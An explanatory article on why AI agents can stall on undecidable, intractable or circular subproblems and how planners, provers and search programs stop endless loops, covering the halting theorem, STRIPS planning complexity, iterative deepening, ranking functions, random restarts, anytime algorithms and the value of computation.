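# How AI agents handle subproblems that could stall them, and what stops endless loops

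## What can make a subproblem run without end?

An AI agent pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result. Most tasks take more than one action, so an agent works on subproblems, which are smaller questions or tasks that serve as steps towards the main one. An agent that has to repair a web shop, for instance, must find the faulty file, work out why the code fails and test a correction. Some subproblems have no answer, have an answer that would take an infeasible amount of computation to find, or depend on what the agent itself is about to do. An agent that will not move on until it has finished such a subproblem stalls, meaning that it spends time or resources without getting closer to finishing. Logicians worked out much of the underlying theory in the 1930s. Stalls have become a more pressing practical problem with agents that run on language models, because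 one request can set off hundreds of actions, each of which costs money.

### The agent's cycle

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal by perceiving its surroundings, tracking their state, deciding, acting, and adjusting to the outcome. The definition doesn't specify how the system is built. It excludes a script that runs the same ten commands whatever happens, and a language model that answers one question and stops.

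When a language model drives an agent, the model makes the decisions and an ordinary program around it, called the harness, does the rest. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper about robots, describes a cycle that coding agents also use. On each turn, the harness assembles the text for the model to read. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to run a function, such as opening a file or moving an arm. The harness runs the function and appends the result to the text, and the next turn begins. The task ends when the model responds without a tool call.

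Under that last rule, the basic cycle ends only when the model stops requesting tools. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of endless loops in agent software, describes the cycle as repeating until the task is complete or the agent reaches a bound on its execution, and it identifies the danger as cycles without an effective bound. A bound on steps, time, tokens or money is a hard limit if code outside the model enforces it.

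Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a maximum length. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought this way before it answers. An agent's cycle of actions therefore contains a smaller cycle of token generation, and either can fail to end.

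Temperature is the setting that controls how the software picks a token. At zero it always takes the most probable one, and at higher values less probable ones get more of a chance. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, ran four of their five models at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so the same question could get different answers on different runs. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that a model can handle in one call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, notes that the input grows with the conversation and that hundreds of tool calls could exhaust the window. This limit does not reliably stop a loop, because managing the window is one of the agent's jobs, and an agent that shortens its own record can carry on.

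### Five causes of a stall

Stalls have different causes and remedies, but they look much the same to a user who sees only that the agent is still busy.

- An undecidable question belongs to a class for which no single procedure always gives the right answer in finite time. Example: an agent must certify, for any program a customer uploads, whether that program will ever finish.
- An intractable question has an answer that a computer could find in principle, at a cost that grows too fast to pay. Example: an agent looks for the cheapest route through 60 towns by pricing every possible order.
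- A circular question refers back to itself or to the agent that is trying to answer it, as the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") does. Example: before choosing an action, an agent tries to predict which action it will choose.
- An infeasible task is one that the agent lacks the tools, permissions or information to complete. Example: an agent must update a database for which nobody has given it the password.
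- Plain repetition needs no difficulty in the subproblem at all. Example: an agent runs a failing test, changes nothing, and runs it again.

Repetition takes two forms, one for each of the two cycles. In a reasoning loop, a language model repeats the same text or line of thought without end. In an action loop, an agent repeats tool calls, retries or hand-offs to other agents without progress.

"Undecidable" describes a class of questions, not a single question. Any particular program, run on a particular input, either halts or does not. If one procedure always answers "halts" and another always answers "does not halt", one of the two must be right about that program and input. But no single procedure can be right about every program and input.

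### The halting theorem

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual short proof, which runs as follows.

1. Suppose that there is a procedure H which correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program halts on that input.
2. Write a new program q that contains H. When q receives the text of a program p, it uses H to determine whether p would halt with its own text as input. If the answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, q halts at once.
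3. Now run q on the text of q. If H's answer is that q halts, q loops for ever. If H's answer is that q does not halt, q halts.
4. Either way H is wrong about q. But H was by assumption never wrong, so there is no such procedure.

A faster computer or a more sophisticated H would not help, because the argument does not depend on either. Most textbooks credit the theorem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which Hamkins and Nenu find only partly accurate. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he does not mention halting in the paper. He did prove other problems undecidable, including whether a given program will ever print a given symbol, which is easy to translate into the halting problem and back. The self-referential argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" comes from Martin Davis.

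If a program halts, someone watching it run will eventually see it halt, but if it never halts, watching cannot establish this, so running the program does not get round the theorem. A program that has run for a week may still stop in the next minute. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for code, observes that no finite run can show that a program will never halt.

A program can also run forever without repeating itself. Hamkins and Nenu describe one that searches for larger and larger twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, and prints a digit for each new pair. When they wrote, it was not known whether there are infinitely many such pairs. If there are only finitely many, the program will eventually print its last digit and keep searching through larger numbers without ever being in the same state twice, so a monitor that checks for repetition would not detect the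 problem.

The example also suggests why halting questions can be so hard. Paulson (2022), in *On Turing machines*, illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem, according to which no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ for any *n* above 2. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample, and anyone who could tell whether that search stops would know whether the theorem is true. The same method would settle many other famous conjectures. A subproblem about a short program may therefore be arbitrarily hard, even if it looks simple.

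Coding agents face other undecidable questions besides whether a program halts. Rice's theorem (1953), which Sultan and colleagues cite, states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Everyday examples in software work include whether two versions of a function always give the same result and whether a certain line can ever run.

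### What the theorem leaves open

It is possible to prove that some programs halt. A program that counts down from 100 to 0 plainly does, and automatic tools have proved termination for far less obvious cases, including Windows device drivers. The halting theorem rules out a procedure that answers correctly for every program, but still allows one that answers correctly when it can and otherwise reports "unknown".

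Language models are rather good at judging whether a program terminates. Sultan and colleagues gave five models 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of an international competition for software verification. About a third of the programs can run for ever on some input. The competition gives 2 points for a correct "terminates" and none for "unknown", and it deducts 32 for declaring that a program terminates when it may not. The researchers drew ten answers per program from each model and recorded "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. Under this rule GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them second and third among the specialised tools. The rule helped weaker models a great deal. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 225 with single answers and 2,895 with the rule.

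The models were much worse at justifying their verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly judged that a program could run for ever, it gave a valid description of the endless path in only 41.4% of cases, and the other models did no better. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. The test also has a limit that better models won't remove. Every program in the collection has a known answer, so it leaves out the programs that nobody has been able to settle. High scores therefore tell us about the programs people ordinarily write and check, and don't count against the theorem. *CWM* describes a similar test with Python versions of such problems, designed on the assumption that undecidability would make them difficult, but two models in reasoning mode got about 94% right at the first attempt.

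The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, but real ones have a fixed amount. A machine with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ different states. If it is deterministic (the present state fixes the next one) and receives no further input, then after 2ⁿ steps it has either halted or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such a machine by running it for 2ⁿ steps. But this is impossible in practice, because even a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, allow 2^1,000,000 states, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

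A repeated state is an unreliable sign of an endless loop in an agent that uses a language model. The agent's text record grows with every turn, so its complete state may never recur even while it repeats the same useless action. If a state did recur at a temperature above zero, that would not prove the agent is trapped, since the model might generate a different next token.

### Questions that are merely too expensive

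The counting argument shows that a question can be decidable and still take too long to answer in practice. The same is true of much smaller problems. Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps and wants to find the best sequence by examining all 10²⁰ of them. At a billion sequences a second, this would take 10¹¹ seconds, or over 3,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in a little over three years, but adding just three steps to the plan would bring the time back to over 3,000 years.

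A planner doesn't need to examine every sequence, because many lead to the same situation and a search program can ignore the duplicates. For example, a step left and then a step right brings a robot back to where it was. Complexity theory addresses whether any method can avoid the explosion in every case. It sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A computer can solve polynomial problems in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube, and these problems count as tractable. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is complete for its class if it is among the hardest there,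 meaning that a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it.

### How hard is planning?

Planning, the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, is the subproblem that agents meet most directly. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied one of the simplest versions of it. STRIPS is a classic notation for planning problems, and in its propositional form a situation is a finite list of conditions, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For example, a robot must hold the key to unlock a door, and afterwards the condition "the door is locked" is false. This version involves no chance, hidden information or arithmetic, yet Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists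 is PSPACE-complete.

The proof that the problem lies in PSPACE shows how a computer can use little memory to find out whether a plan exists, even when the plan itself may be too long to write down. With 100 conditions there are 2¹⁰⁰ situations, about 10³⁰, and a shortest plan may have to pass through an enormous number of them. To test whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from situation A to situation B, the computer tries every possible halfway point C and tests whether *N*/2 steps suffice from A to C and again from C to B. It tests each half in the same way, down to single steps. Because the length halves each time, there are only about 100 levels, and the computer has to remember roughly one halfway point for each. That takes some 10,000 bits in all, which would fit in the memory of a pocket calculator. The search can still take an enormous amount of time, because the top level alone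 has about 10³⁰ halfway points to try.

Bylander also showed that nothing in PSPACE is harder than STRIPS planning, by translating the rules of a computer with limited memory into planning actions, one for each thing the computer can do at each place in its memory. A method that solved all STRIPS problems quickly would therefore solve everything in PSPACE quickly. Researchers generally assume that no such method exists, though nobody had proved it when the paper appeared.

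Simplifying the actions often leaves the problem hard. It remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions, both positive, and two postconditions. If actions can make conditions true but never false, a shortest plan needs no more steps than there are conditions. The problem is then NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Polynomial algorithms exist under much tighter restrictions, for example if each action has only positive preconditions and changes a single condition. These restrictions cover a slightly modified version of the blocks world, an old exercise in stacking blocks in a given order. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026) reports that the exact difficulty is unknown for actions with just one precondition and one postcondition.

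These results all describe the worst case. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) notes that many planners succeed in a wide range of domains despite the theorem, and it reports Bylander's explanation that they exploit the structure of the particular domain. That seems right, and it means that PSPACE-completeness is a poor predictor of whether a given agent will stall in practice. On the usual assumption, though, it does rule out a general planner that is guaranteed to finish in reasonable time.

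When a planning problem includes numeric quantities, even the guarantee that a planner will finish is gone. Malte Helmert showed in 2002 that such planning is undecidable in general. A program that raises and lowers counters and compares them with zero can be rewritten as a planning problem. Each instruction becomes an action that changes the counters, true-or-false conditions record which instruction comes next, and the goal is that the program has stopped. A plan then exists exactly if the program halts. Two counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so a procedure that decided all such planning problems would also decide the halting problem, which the halting theorem rules out.

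Helal and Lakemeyer (2025) show in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable* that a computer can always decide whether a plan exists when a problem has only two numeric variables, actions only add fixed amounts to them, and preconditions are linear comparisons. Earlier work had shown that adding a single true-or-false variable makes the problem undecidable. The difficulty arises because numbers can grow without limit, which gives the planner infinitely many situations to consider.

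A program can search for a plan exhaustively by trying every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on. This search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may never end if the task is infeasible.

The third result concerns planning under partial observation, where actions have uncertain effects and the agent has incomplete information about its situation. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes agents with language models in these terms. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that if there is no limit on the number of steps (an "infinite horizon"), it is undecidable whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), this holds even in what seems to be the simplest case, where the agent observes nothing and carries out a fixed list of actions. A list of a thousand actions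 may fall just short of the threshold while a longer one exceeds it, and there is no general way to calculate the length beyond which trying longer lists is pointless.

A language-model agent normally picks a next action that looks promising and sees what happens. It does not normally attempt the calculation that the theorem shows to be impossible, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to freeze. But the theorem does mean that no general method could tell the agent in advance, for every task of this kind, whether persisting will succeed. If plans have a maximum length and there are finitely many actions and observations, there are only finitely many plans, and a computer can in principle check them all. For an agent that observes nothing and has 10 actions and 20 steps, there are again 10²⁰ plans, and finding no adequate plan among them would leave open whether 21 steps might have been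 enough.

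## How do planners and search programs avoid running forever?

Most planning programs finish in practice, even though planning is intractable in the worst case and some versions of it are undecidable. To achieve this, designers let the programs use more memory or time, return a less than perfect answer, or sometimes stop without one.

### Searching without going in circles

A planner explores situations by considering actions that lead from one to another. In depth-first search, it follows one line of actions as far as it can, then returns to the last point where it had another option and tries that. This method needs little memory because the planner stores only the line it is following. But if a robot can step left and right, its planner may follow a line that goes back and forth between two squares forever. Korf (1985) points out in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening* that a depth-first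 search may never end if it neither limits the length of a line nor checks for repeated situations.

The program checks for duplicates by recording every situation it reaches and abandoning any line that leads to a recorded one. It then explores each situation at most once, so the search must end if there are finitely many situations. If it ends without reaching the goal, there is no plan. Recording situations can take a lot of memory, since a problem with 100 true-or-false conditions can have about 10³⁰ of them. The search is also no longer guaranteed to end when a problem contains numbers that can grow without limit, because it may never run out of new situations.

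A depth cut-off limits the number of steps in a plan. With a finite set of actions, a search with a cut-off always ends, but Korf notes that a cut-off that is too low misses the solution and one that is too high takes a great deal of time. A cut-off equal to the number of possible situations never misses a solution, because a shortest plan never passes through the same situation twice. With 10³⁰ situations, that cut-off is too high to be useful in practice. A time limit has the same weakness, and the result also depends on how fast the computer is.

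Iterative deepening removes the need to guess a depth limit. The program searches to a depth of one step, then starts again and searches to two steps, then three, until it finds a plan. It always finds a shortest one, and it needs no more memory than a depth-first search. Starting again adds little work when each situation allows many actions, because most of the situations are then at the deepest level. With 10 actions per situation, a search to depth six generates the million situations at the last level once, the 100,000 at the level above twice, the 10,000 above that three times, and so on, for a total of 1,234,560. A single search to depth six generates 1,111,110, so the repetition adds only 11%. With two actions per situation the overhead is larger, but the total still stays below four times the size of the last level. Korf proved that when no two sequences of actions lead to the same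 situation, no search without extra information about the problem can do better by more than a constant factor, in either time or memory.

Korf tested a version of the method on the Fifteen Puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame to put them in order. The program estimated the remaining moves by adding up how far each tile was from its place. It raised its limit on the estimated total length of the solution rather than on depth. It solved all 100 random starting positions, taking a median of 30 minutes on a computer of the time, and its solutions averaged 53 moves. A*, a standard method that uses the same estimate but stores every situation it generates, ran out of memory after about 30,000 situations and solved none. Today's computers have far more memory, but larger puzzles still fill it.

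Iterative deepening keeps no record of the situations it has reached, so it explores every route to each one. In Korf's example, each step leads to just one new situation but can be taken in two ways, so the number of routes doubles with each step. If the task is infeasible, iterative deepening also runs forever unless something else stops it.

### Solving an easier problem instead

The estimate in the Fifteen Puzzle is the exact solution to an easier puzzle where tiles can slide through one another. Simplifying a problem by dropping some of its rules is called relaxation. In STRIPS planning, the usual relaxation lets actions make conditions true but never false, and ignores any requirement that a condition be false. A robot that walks from the hall to the kitchen then counts as being in both rooms.

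This version is easy to solve. The program starts with the conditions that hold, adds everything that the available actions can make true, and repeats until nothing new appears. Every round before the last adds at least one condition, so with 100 conditions there can be at most 101 rounds. If the goal never appears, the original task is infeasible too, because any real plan would also work under the relaxed rules. This catches some infeasible tasks before a long search begins. If the goal does appear, the original task may still be infeasible, because the relaxed plan may depend on the robot being in two places at once.

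Approximation keeps the original rules but accepts a solution that is close to the best. Suppose the agent wants the cheapest round trip through 60 towns, and a direct journey never costs more than a detour. The agent can quickly find the cheapest network of roads that connects all the towns. This network costs no more than the best round trip, since removing one leg from that trip would leave a network connecting every town. The agent then travels round the network, using each road twice but skipping towns it has already visited. Its route therefore costs at most twice as much as the best one, which the agent never has to find. Without the assumption about detours, no fast method can guarantee to stay within any fixed multiple of the best price, unless NP-complete problems have fast solutions.

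### Proving that a loop ends

A coding agent often has to work out instead whether a loop in an existing program will end. Suppose the program works through a queue of jobs, and each step either finishes a small job or splits a large job into three small ones. To show that the program will stop, we can count each large job as 4 and each small job as 1, and track the total instead of the queue's length, which grows when a job is split. Finishing a small job lowers the total by 1, and so does splitting a large job, which removes 4 and adds 3. The total is a whole number that cannot fall below zero, so the program must stop. A queue of five large jobs and two small ones has a total of 22, so the program will clear it in exactly 22 steps.

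The total in this example is a ranking function, a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. Turing proposed this way of proving termination in 1949. A quantity that halves at each step (1, ½, ¼ and so on) does not prove termination, because it can keep falling forever without reaching zero.

A prover can find the weights in the example by treating them as unknowns. Let a large job count as *a* and a small one as *b*. Finishing a small job must lower the total by at least 1, so *b* ≥ 1. Splitting a large job must too, so *a* − 3*b* ≥ 1. The smallest solution is *b* = 1 and *a* = 4. In most real loops, the inequalities also contain the program's variables and must hold for every value those variables can take, so there are infinitely many requirements. A theorem called Farkas' lemma reduces them to a finite list of linear inequalities that standard software can solve quickly.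 Bagnara, Mesnard and colleagues (2010) present two algorithms of this kind, one based on work from 1991 and the other on work from 2004, and observe that both find a linear ranking function under exactly the same conditions.

Some loops end even though they have no ranking function of this form. If a user decides at each split how many small jobs to create, no fixed weight for a large job is always high enough. The program still ends, because every step either reduces the number of large jobs or leaves it unchanged and reduces the number of small ones.

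Large programs may need several ranking functions, each covering some of the program's behaviour. The prover must then show that at least one function's value has fallen between any two points in the loop, however many rounds apart. Checking only single steps isn't enough, because a program could lower *x* while raising *y*, then lower *y* while raising *x*, and repeat this forever.

One type of prover builds its set of ranking functions gradually. It starts with a guess and looks for a path through the loop that the guess doesn't cover. If the program can repeat that path forever, the prover has found an endless loop. If it can't, the prover looks for a ranking function for that path, adds it to the set and tries again. *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko) describes a prover that can handle more than 20,000 lines of code, including nested loops and pointers,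 and reports tests on device drivers.

Because of the halting theorem, no such prover can prove or disprove termination for every program. A prover may keep refining its set of ranking functions forever, so it needs a time limit, after which it returns "unknown".

### What an "unknown" is worth

A prover that always answers "unknown" is never wrong, but it is useless. SV-COMP, the software verification competition, gives 2 points for a correct "terminates" and deducts 32 for a wrong one, so that answer gains points on average only if it has more than a 32/34 chance of being right, or about 94%. The competition deducts 16 points for reporting an endless loop that doesn't exist. It gives 1 point for correctly reporting an endless loop, but only with a valid witness, which is a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program can follow forever.

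In 2026, Sultan and colleagues tested language models, giving each the same instructions, which described the penalties and recommended abstaining when in doubt. They collected 20 answers per program and averaged scores over 100 random draws, either of one answer or of ten answers combined by their voting rule, which returns "unknown" if any disagree. UAutomizer, one of the competing tools, checked the witnesses. The table includes the official results of the top three tools.

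| System | Score with one answer | Score with ten answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| PROTON (tool) | 3,685 | – |
| UAutomizer (tool) | 3,334 | – |
| AProVE (tool) | 2,219 | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |
| Highest possible | 4,079 | 4,079 |

When the models gave single answers, even GPT-5 scored below UAutomizer. Much of the caution rewarded by the scoring came from the voting rule, not the models. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 0.5% of the time and Claude 0.3%. Voting raised these rates to 3% and 8%, and Qwen's from 2% to 23%. A developer who wants an agent to admit uncertainty about a loop may therefore do better to compare several answers than to rely on the model to abstain. This takes ten calls to the model, with an average input of roughly 10,000 tokens each. The tools ran under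 a limit of 15 minutes of processor time, so the scores compare accuracy, not the amount of computation used.

Scores fell as programs got longer. GPT-5 made almost no errors on simple loops and recursion but failed on 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs, in which several parts run at the same time. Most of the models' invalid witnesses were well-formed graphs that didn't describe a real endless path. The models did better when they could give a condition on the inputs, such as "the program runs forever if *x* is negative and *y* is zero". On 40 short programs, Claude gave exactly the right condition in 87% of its answers and a correct graph in 80%. On 40 harder programs with products and squares, it gave the right condition in 77%.

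A correct "terminates" verdict earns full marks in this test without a ranking function or any other proof, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on these verdicts. The specialised tools don't always supply a proof either. According to Sultan and colleagues, the winner, PROTON, falls back on "high-confidence" checks when it can't find an endless loop.

### Heavy tails and random restarts

Even a search that is certain to finish can take an unpredictable amount of time. Many search programs have to choose between options that look equally good, and if they choose at random, the running time can differ enormously between two runs on the same problem. In *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) found that a few extreme cases dominate the average, a pattern economists already knew from incomes. They believed they were the first to find it in purely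 computational data.

In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues ran a search program 10,000 times on each of several problems. One problem was to complete a partly filled 11-by-11 grid so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack (a return to an earlier choice), but one in 200 was still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% were unfinished after a million.

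The researchers modelled such running times with a heavy-tailed distribution. The probability that a run takes longer than *x* is then roughly *C*·*x*^−α for large *x*, where *C* is a constant and α lies between 0 and 2. If α is ½, for example, waiting 100 times as long reduces the share of unfinished runs only by a factor of ten. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. A real search through finitely many options has a finite mean, but the researchers saw that measured averages can still jump around however many runs are added.

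Gomes and colleagues suggest that the long runs come from bad early choices. In a timetable, a few difficult classes may determine where most of the others can go. A run that places the difficult classes first may finish almost at once. Another may start with easy classes, place one of them badly, and then work through an exponential number of arrangements that cannot succeed. The program will eventually return to the bad choice, but abandoning the run and starting again with new random choices is much quicker.

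Restarts can save a lot of time. For example, if a run takes 1 second with probability one half and 10,000 seconds otherwise, the mean without restarts is ½ × 1 + ½ × 10,000, or about 5,000 seconds. If the program instead stops any run that hasn't finished after 1 second and starts a new one, each attempt takes 1 second and succeeds with probability one half. The program then needs two attempts on average, so the mean is 2 seconds. The chance that it needs more than 20 seconds is less than one in a million.

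The experiments also showed large time savings. A program called Satz took 108 minutes to solve a planning problem about moving packages by truck and aeroplane. With random choices and restarts, it took 95 seconds on average. A circuit design problem that the original program had not solved in over 24 hours took 165 seconds. On a blocks-world problem, the time fell only from 30 minutes to 23, and the researchers found no sign of a heavy tail there.

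Restarts help only if the cut-off is suitable. In the package problem, the program needed the fewest backtracks on average, 1,861, when it restarted after every 16. With a cut-off of 4, the average rose to 147,816 because hardly any run could succeed so quickly, and with a cut-off of 128,000 it was 307,550. If every run took exactly 100 seconds, a program that restarted after 99 seconds would never finish. The program also has to make different choices after a restart, which a deterministic program won't do.

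If the distribution of running times is known, the best strategy is to restart after the same fixed time on every run. If it isn't, a program can use a sequence of cut-offs that Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published in 1993:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Whenever the program has completed two runs of one length, it immediately does a run of twice that length. The first seven runs therefore have lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 4, which adds up to 4 units of time for each length. As the sequence continues, the program keeps dividing its time about equally between the lengths in use. The number of lengths grows only with the logarithm of the total time, so a suitable length always gets a reasonable share. With one second as the unit, the program needs about 2.2 seconds on average in the small example, even though it has no information about the running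 times.

*Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) states the general guarantee that if the best possible strategy takes an expected time *T*, the Luby sequence takes at most a constant times *T* log *T*. No strategy that starts without knowing the distribution of running times can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The paper applies restarts to robot motion planning by random sampling. In one of its examples, the original program would most likely have run forever, and even running 64 copies in parallel would not have been a practical fix.

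A guarantee to within a logarithmic factor can still be too weak in practice. Gomes and colleagues found that the Luby sequence often took too long to reach useful cut-offs, and they preferred a fixed cut-off found by trial and error. In *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances*, Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007) compute one schedule for a whole set of problems, which suits a program that solves many similar ones.

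Restarts can make a search run forever when the task has no solution. A systematic search proves there is no solution by running to the end, but a program that always restarts after 16 backtracks may never get that far. The Luby sequence avoids this if there are finitely many options, because one of its runs will eventually be long enough to cover them all.

### Algorithms that always have an answer ready

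A search with restarts still returns nothing until it succeeds, so a robot that has to act in three seconds can't rely on it. Dean and Boddy's *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988) describes a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects emerge from behind a screen at irregular intervals, and the robot must identify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but a correct answer is useless once the object has gone. A fast approximation algorithm with a fixed running time doesn't solve this problem, because it may still take longer than the robot has.

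Dean and Boddy used the term "anytime algorithms" for the methods they wanted. Such an algorithm can stop at any moment and return an answer, and its answers improve predictably with more time. It should also pause and resume with almost no overhead, so that the robot can switch between objects. Many existing methods already meet these requirements. For example, a route planner can start with any valid route through the 60 towns and keep swapping pairs of towns whenever this makes the route shorter. If interrupted, it returns the shortest route it has found so far.

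Iterative deepening can play the same role in chess, and one early documented use was in the program Chess 4.5. The program has a best move after each depth it completes, so it can play the most recent one when time runs out.

A similar trick works for an algorithm that needs to know its deadline before it starts. The program runs it with a budget of 1 second, then 2, then 4, then 8, and keeps the latest completed result. At any moment after the first second, that result comes from a run with a budget of more than a quarter of the total time so far. The program therefore takes at most about four times as long to reach a given result as it would if it knew the deadline.

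Dean and Boddy use a performance profile, a curve that plots an answer's value against the time spent computing it. For an ordinary algorithm, the curve stays at zero until the algorithm finishes and then jumps. For many anytime algorithms, it rises steeply at first and then flattens. If the conveyor robot has two objects to identify, it should give the next moment of computing to the one whose curve is rising faster. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys systems that combine several anytime algorithms, such as a robot whose planner depends on what its vision program has found. Dividing the time between the algorithms and choosing the best moment to interrupt them is a separate decision problem.

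Some subproblems have no useful partial answers. A partial identification may still be useful, but knowing half of a password won't unlock anything, and an hour of failing to prove that a program halts doesn't produce an approximate proof. For such problems, an anytime algorithm can only return "unknown" until it finds the answer.

### Running several methods at once

When nobody knows which method will work, a program can alternate between them. If it gives two methods equal time, it needs at most about twice as long as the faster one would alone, even if the other never finishes. Gomes and colleagues report that such mixtures work well when the methods have heavy-tailed running times, because the methods are unlikely to all run very long on the same problem.

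An agent can search for a plan and, in parallel, for a proof that no plan exists. If the second search could find a proof for every infeasible task in a class, one of the two searches would always finish, and the class would be decidable. An undecidable class must therefore contain infeasible tasks on which both searches run forever.

In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin extended interleaving to all possible programs. He recalls getting the idea from work by Andrei Kolmogorov, who had used a universal computer to define how much information an object contains. Levin noticed that a similar construction gives an algorithm that is optimal, up to a constant factor, for any search problem. A search problem here is one where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. In factoring, for example, it can check an answer by multiplying the factors.

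*Universal Search* (2003) describes a simple version. The search lists all possible programs and gives the first half of the computing time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. It checks every output and stops when one is a correct solution. Most of the programs are nonsense and many never halt, but each can use only its own share of the time. The *i*-th program gets 1/2^*i* of the time, so if it is the fastest one that solves the problem, the search takes at most 2^*i* times as long as that program would alone, not counting the time spent checking outputs. When the problem is factoring a number, for example, this multiple stays the same however large the number is.

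Nobody needs to know which program is the best, or even that it exists, but the constant factor makes the method impractical in most cases. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives the bound in terms of program length:

*T*_U(*x*) ≤ 2^ℓ(*A*) · *T*_A(*x*)

Here *T*_U(*x*) is the time the universal search needs for problem *x*, *T*_A(*x*) is the time the best solver *A* needs, and ℓ(*A*) is the length of *A* in bits. Each extra bit in *A* doubles the bound. A 100-bit program is only about as long as twelve characters of text, but 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. If this program solved the problem in a billionth of a second, the bound for the universal search would be about 40 trillion years.

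*Universal Search* mentions an algorithm by Marcus Hutter that reduces the factor to 5 but adds a large fixed running time. Before it gains anything, the algorithm has to search through mathematical proofs for programs that are provably correct and fast. *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (Trevisan, 2010) examines whether the factor could grow polynomially with program length rather than exponentially. A more practical approach is to write the programs in a language that gives short codes to those likely to be useful. If the right program then takes only 20 bits, the factor is about a million, which may be acceptable when each attempt is very fast.

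Even with a better code, Levin's search runs forever on a problem that has no solution, because no output passes the check, unless an outside time limit stops it.

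## How should an agent decide when to stop thinking?

An anytime algorithm can return an answer at any moment, so an agent that uses one has to decide when to stop. It should stop when further improvements to the answer are no longer worth the extra computing time. This decision is part of metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop.

### The value of a computation

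The usual approach treats a computation as an action with a benefit and a cost. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace this idea to 1968, when Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good proposed it independently, Good as a way to control search in chess. Eric Horvitz, and later Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, developed it into a theory of how AI programs could control their own reasoning. The value of a computation *c* is

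VOC(*c*) = E[max U after *c*] − max U now − cost(*c*)

Here "max U now" is the value the agent expects from the action that currently looks best. Another action may look best after the computation, and E averages over the computation's possible results. The cost usually comes from the delay. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) states the resulting rule that the agent should run the computation with the highest value and act as soon as no computation has a positive value.

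A computation helps only if it might change the agent's choice. Suppose an order from supplier A is worth 50 points, and one from supplier B is worth either 30 or 60 with equal probability, or 45 on average. Without further thought, the agent picks A. If it reads B's contract first, it learns what B is worth and picks the better order, which gives it 50 or 60 points, or 55 on average. Reading the contract is worth 5 points, minus the points lost to the time it takes. If A were worth 65, the agent would choose A whatever was in the contract, so reading it would waste time.

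The same reasoning determines how long to run an anytime algorithm. Suppose thinking for *t* seconds adds 100(1 − 2^−*t*) points and each second subtracts 5.

| Seconds | Points earned | Added by the last second | Total cost | Net result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 10 | 65 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 15 | 72.5 |
| 4 | 93.75 | 6.25 | 20 | 73.75 |
| 5 | 96.875 | 3.125 | 25 | 71.875 |

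The fourth second adds 6.25 points, which justifies the extra time, but the fifth adds only 3.125, which doesn't. The agent should stop after four seconds, even though its answer is still improving.

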